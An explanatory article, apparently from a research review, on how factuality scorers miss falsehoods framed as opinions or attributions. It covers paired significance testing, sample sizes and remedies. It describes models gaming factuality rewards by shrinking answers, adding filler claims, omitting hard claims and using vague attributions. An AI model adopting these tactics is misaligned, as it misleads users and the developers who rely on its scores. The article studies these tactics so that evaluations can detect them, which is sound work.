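$$\text{miss rate}_k = \frac{\text{falsehoods not counted as false}}{\text{falsehoods tested}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate}_k = \frac{\text{truths counted as false}}{\text{truths tested}}.$$

The test includes true claims to detect a scorer that gets the right result for the wrong reason. Suppose a scorer looks for evidence that something is "wonderful", finds none and marks the whole sentence false. It would seem to catch the false claim about viruses, but it would also reject the true claim about bacteria.

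A language model can write the reworded claims, but people should check them. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had one model reword 191,817 true and false claims in five styles, such as "It is widely acknowledged that…". A second model checked that each rewording kept the original claim, and about 92% passed. But one of their sample rewordings reduces "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" to a sentence that mentions only Texas. If the original had named the wrong Texan city, the rewording would have removed the error, and a scorer would have been right to accept it.

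Rewordings that change the original claim make a scorer look easier to evade than it is. *AtomEval* (2026) tested rewordings meant to fool fact-checkers and counted a success only if the rewording preserved the original claim. The usual measure, which counts every changed verdict, overestimated how often the attacks worked.

It also helps to include a plain paraphrase, such as "Antibiotics are able to kill viruses", because a scorer may react to any change of wording. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that five automatic factuality metrics were biased against heavily paraphrased text. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) compared how metrics for summaries responded to factual corrections and to harmless edits. Only one, which used ChatGPT as the judge, consistently distinguished the two.

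Finally, the evaluator should score some identical texts twice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some verdicts will therefore change between frames by chance.

### A worked example with 200 falsehoods

Suppose a scorer produces these invented results on 200 falsehoods and 200 matched truths.

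| Frame | Falsehoods missed | Miss rate | Truths counted as false | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 20 | 10% | 6 | 3% |
| "I think" | 36 | 18% | 8 | 4% |
| Evaluation | 84 | 42% | 10 | 5% |
| Recommendation | 64 | 32% | 12 | 6% |
| Attribution | 150 | 75% | 4 | 2% |

The scorer clearly misses far more falsehoods in attributions than in plain assertions. The eight-point gap between "I think" statements and plain assertions is less obvious and needs a significance test. Both rows cover the same 200 falsehoods, so the test should compare the two versions of each one.

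| | "I think" version counted | "I think" version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version counted | 156 | 24 |
| Plain version missed | 8 | 12 |

The 168 falsehoods with the same result in both versions reveal nothing about which wording is easier to miss. If the wording made no difference, the other 32 would split about evenly, but they split 24 to 8. *McNemar's test*, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, measures how surprising that split is. With $b = 24$ and $c = 8$,

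$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{16^2}{32} = 8.0,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.6 to 13.4 percentage points. A test that treated the two rows as separate sets of falsehoods would give a p-value of about 0.02, because it would ignore the fact that some falsehoods are hard to catch in any wording.

Statistical software offers several versions of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five and advise against the exact conditional version and the one with a continuity correction, because both too often miss real differences. In one of their medical examples, with 161 patients, the exact conditional version gives a p-value of 0.053 and the ordinary one 0.033. They recommend the ordinary version or the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the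 probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the example here, that gives

$$p_{\text{mid}} = 2\sum_{x=0}^{8}\binom{32}{x}\frac{1}{2^{32}} - \binom{32}{8}\frac{1}{2^{32}} = 0.0070 - 0.0024 = 0.0046.$$

The mid-p version never exceeded its nominal 5% false-positive rate in the 9,595 scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues tried. The ordinary version sometimes did, but its rate never went above 5.4%.

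An evaluator who compares each of the four embedded frames with plain assertions is running four tests and should correct for multiple comparisons, for example with Holm's method.

### How many falsehoods detect a ten-point difference

The number depends on how often the two wordings get different results. Let $D$ be the share of falsehoods that the scorer misses in exactly one of the two versions, and $d$ the difference in miss rates to be detected. A formula that Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, take from earlier work gives the number of pairs:

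$$N = \frac{\left[z_{1-\alpha}\,D + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{D^2-d^2}\right]^2}{D\,d^2}.$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. A two-sided test, which also allows for errors being easier to catch in the embedded wording, uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. The ranges in the one-sided column cover the four calculation methods that Düvel and Kopiez compare.

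| Falsehoods missed in only one version | Pairs needed, one-sided | Pairs needed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 113–134 | 145 |
| 30% | 179–199 | 228 |
| 50% | 305–326 | 388 |

In the worked example, the scorer missed 16% of the falsehoods in one version but not the other. With that share, 200 pairs are more than enough for a two-sided test, and they remain enough until the share reaches about a quarter. An evaluator who doesn't know the share can estimate it from a small pilot.

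The falsehoods also need to be reasonably independent. For studies in which each of $n$ people judges $k$ pairs, Düvel and Kopiez calculate the effective number of pairs as $nk/C$, where $C$ lies between 1 and $k$. By analogy, 50 medical misconceptions with four falsehoods each could count as anywhere from 50 to 200 independent pairs.

### Why training could favour such wording

High miss rates matter more when a developer uses the scorer to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, the scorer gives each a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer with higher rewards more likely.

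FactGRPO, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, shows how much a model could gain by moving a false claim into another frame. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$ extracted, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1\log(1+S) + \lambda_2\,(\text{relevance}).$$

An answer with eight supported claims and two false ones has a first term of 8/11, or 0.73. If the model words the two falsehoods as opinions and the extractor drops them, the term rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If the model attributes them to "some experts" and the verifier confirms that such experts exist, all ten claims count as supported and the term rises to 10/11, or 0.91. The second term also rises, because the answer now has more supported claims. This kind of scorer therefore rewards a vague attribution more than an opinion, and rewards both more than the same falsehood stated as fact.

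### What factuality training has been shown to reward

Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods in October 2026, training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each. None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model, and the rewards favoured length, format or brevity.

- **FAITH** gives a reward designed for short questions. On biographies, its answers shrank until they contained an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Precision, the share of claims with support, was the highest of all at 37.4%, because there was almost nothing left to get wrong.
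- **KnowRL** also has a reward designed for short questions. Its biographies grew longer and less accurate, and precision fell from 35.1% to 28.1%.
- **FactGRPO** credits any supported claim, even one that doesn't address the question. Its reward rose with the number of these "filler" claims, which appeared in 36% of its biographies.

The reward has a weakness that a model could exploit, but the 36% does not show that FactGRPO taught the model to add filler. All the methods that gave long answers produced filler, in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, and 36% is at the bottom of that range. FactGRPO's training was also much shorter than in the original work, so the model had less opportunity to exploit the weakness.

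The original work, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), found signs of exploitation. When the reward ignored relevance, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some facts were irrelevant. Adding relevance to the reward raised this to 54.4%. Weighting detail heavily then lowered it to 45.7%, although the answers contained 88% more factual claims than the untrained model's.

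Omission and vagueness are harder to detect because they leave the scorer no claim to count. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore do not score claims that a text omits or words too vaguely to check. A research report can therefore score well while avoiding its most difficult claims. This follows from how the metrics work, but the survey doesn't measure how often it happens.

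There is good evidence for omission. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported or contradicted sentences and 0 otherwise. They also measured how much of a checklist of relevant points each answer covered.

| Model | Answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
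|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |

Both models learned to write fewer factual sentences. But the judge in this study could label a sentence as needing no factual attribution, which exempted it from the reward, and opinions and advice would often fit that label. The researchers don't report how many sentences received it, so the models could have rephrased some factual sentences as exempt ones instead of dropping them.

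In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers got much shorter within a few training steps, so omission probably explains a good part of the drop. The researchers then added a penalty for very short answers, which stops a model from answering with almost nothing. However, the model can safely reach the minimum length by adding exempt sentences.

### Does training increase opinion and attribution wording?

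No known study measures whether training against a claim-level score makes a model use more opinions or attributions. The closest evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction rather than claim-level accuracy. The frequency of "weasel words", which include "many experts say" and "it could be argued", rose by 26.8% in a simulated shop, 9.9% in a test covering 100 AI assistant roles and about 9.8% on political questions.

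This shows that reinforcement learning can change how often a model uses such phrases, but not that a factuality reward would have the same effect, since users may just like how the phrases sound. The category is also broad enough to include an advertising claim that a product "may" help in "some" cases, which could be an honest hedge. Human annotators barely agreed on the labels for the study's categories, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, although the model that did the labelling agreed better with the human majority.

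A direct experiment would start with three copies of one model and train them on the same questions:

- One copy gets a reward from a scorer that skips opinions and advice and checks attributions only as reports of speech.
- One copy gets a reward from a scorer that includes embedded claims.
- One copy gets a reward only for relevance, to show how much the wording changes without any factuality reward.

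Each version needs several training runs, because a single run could drift by chance. The models answer new questions before and after training. Annotators, who don't know which model wrote each answer, record the share of propositions in each frame and judge whether each proposition is true, including the embedded ones.

The accuracy judgements are needed because a change in wording can be an improvement. For example, a model that learns to write "probably" before its weakest claims has become more honest. These invented figures show what the worrying result would look like for the copy whose scorer skips embedded content.

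| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions, false of total | 68 of 850 | 35 of 700 |
| Embedded propositions, false of total | 12 of 150 | 45 of 300 |
| Rate from plain assertions only | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Rate from all propositions | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The developer would report that the falsehood rate had fallen by more than a third, but the answers would contain the same number of falsehoods as before.

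Human annotators should label at least a sample of the frames, because software misses many. *FACTWASH* (2026), which detects AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, reports that automatic detection levels off at about half of hedges and attributions when the wording is open-ended. If training moved a model from "some experts argue" to phrases the detector didn't recognise, the share of attributions would seem to fall.

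### Comparing the remedies

Scoring embedded content is the only remedy here that changes the penalty for a false opinion or attribution. It needs an extractor that seldom produces spurious claims. Training may also shift errors to whichever frame still has the highest miss rate. Similarly, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models trained to stay faithful to supplied documents learned to copy them, and that common defences only moved the exploit elsewhere. A developer who trains against a scorer should therefore repeat the paired test afterwards, with new falsehoods and wordings that the scorer's designers haven't seen.

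**Reporting the share of text left unscored** takes much less work. If that share rises from 20% to 35% on the same questions, someone should read the unscored sentences, because the figure doesn't show whether they contain errors. It also misses attributed statements when the extractor keeps them as claims about what experts argue, so the evaluator should separately report the share of claims scored only on whether the source made them.

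Answers with nothing to score should be reported separately. FAITH's precision on general instructions was 10.1% when Amatya and colleagues scored such answers as zero, and 78.1% when they excluded them.

Requiring answers to be informative discourages omission. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues also tried a reward that gave 50% of its weight to having no unsupported sentences, 40% to checklist coverage and 10% to relevance. With this reward, Qwen's coverage rose from 45.9% to 49.9%, and its share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 27.3%, compared with 41.2% under the stricter reward. With a reward for coverage alone, only 9.7% of answers were fully supported. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise combines a factual checklist with a reward for truthfulness.

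But a checklist does little to account for how an answer frames a point. The judge in *From Refuse to Richness* marks each point as "covered" or "missing", and its published instructions don't include checking whether the answer presents the point as true. "Some experts argue that antibiotics don't work on colds" might well count as covering the fact that they don't. A stricter checklist would give credit only for points that the answer presents as true.

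| Remedy | Omitted claims | False claims in opinions | False claims in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score embedded content | No effect | Counts them | Counts them if the answer endorses them |
| Report unscored text | No effect | Shows a rise in opinions, not in errors | Needs a separate figure for reports of speech |
| Require informativeness | Penalises omission | Little effect | Little effect unless credit requires endorsement |

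A falsehood rate needs the first remedy. The other two are useful checks on a model whose rate has improved suspiciously fast.

### The cost to honest uncertainty

All three remedies could make a model less likely to express uncertainty. If false claims count as errors even when hedged, and a checklist penalises omissions, a model might learn to guess confidently or to leave out anything uncertain.

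That risk arises only if an evaluator treats all cautious wording alike. "Zinc probably shortens a cold" expresses how likely the claim is, so an evaluator can check the hedge as well as the claim. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, then about 70% of the claims a model hedges with it should be true. A model that meets this standard is *calibrated*. "Some experts argue that zinc shortens a cold" gives no probability, so an evaluator can't judge whether the phrase was too confident or too cautious by counting how many such claims are true.

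Existing methods can measure how models express confidence or train them to express it better. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) scores how decisive an answer sounds, which is more precise than labeling it hedged or unhedged. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question, then trains it to use hedges that match. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, the model gives a separate confidence figure for each claim. The reward for accurate claims applies only to the words that state them, so it doesn't push the confidence figures up or down.

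An evaluator can score stated confidence with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better. If a model states probability $p$ for claims of which a share $q$ are true, its average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2.$$

When 70% of the claims are true, a model scores 0.30 for stating them all as certain, 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance, and 0.21 for giving each the correct 70%. Lower scores are better, so accurate hedging does best. The evaluator can publish this score next to the falsehood rate.

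The two kinds of wording overlap somewhat. "Zinc may shorten a cold" conveys so little about how likely the effect is that hardly any result would count against it, so it is closer to the attribution than to "probably". Some attributions are also honest reports of uncertainty, such as "Trials of zinc disagree", which gives no probability but makes a claim about the evidence that a verifier can check.

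Checklists should also count "Nobody knows yet whether this works" as fully covering a point that the evidence doesn't settle. Otherwise a model would have to guess or accept a lower score.
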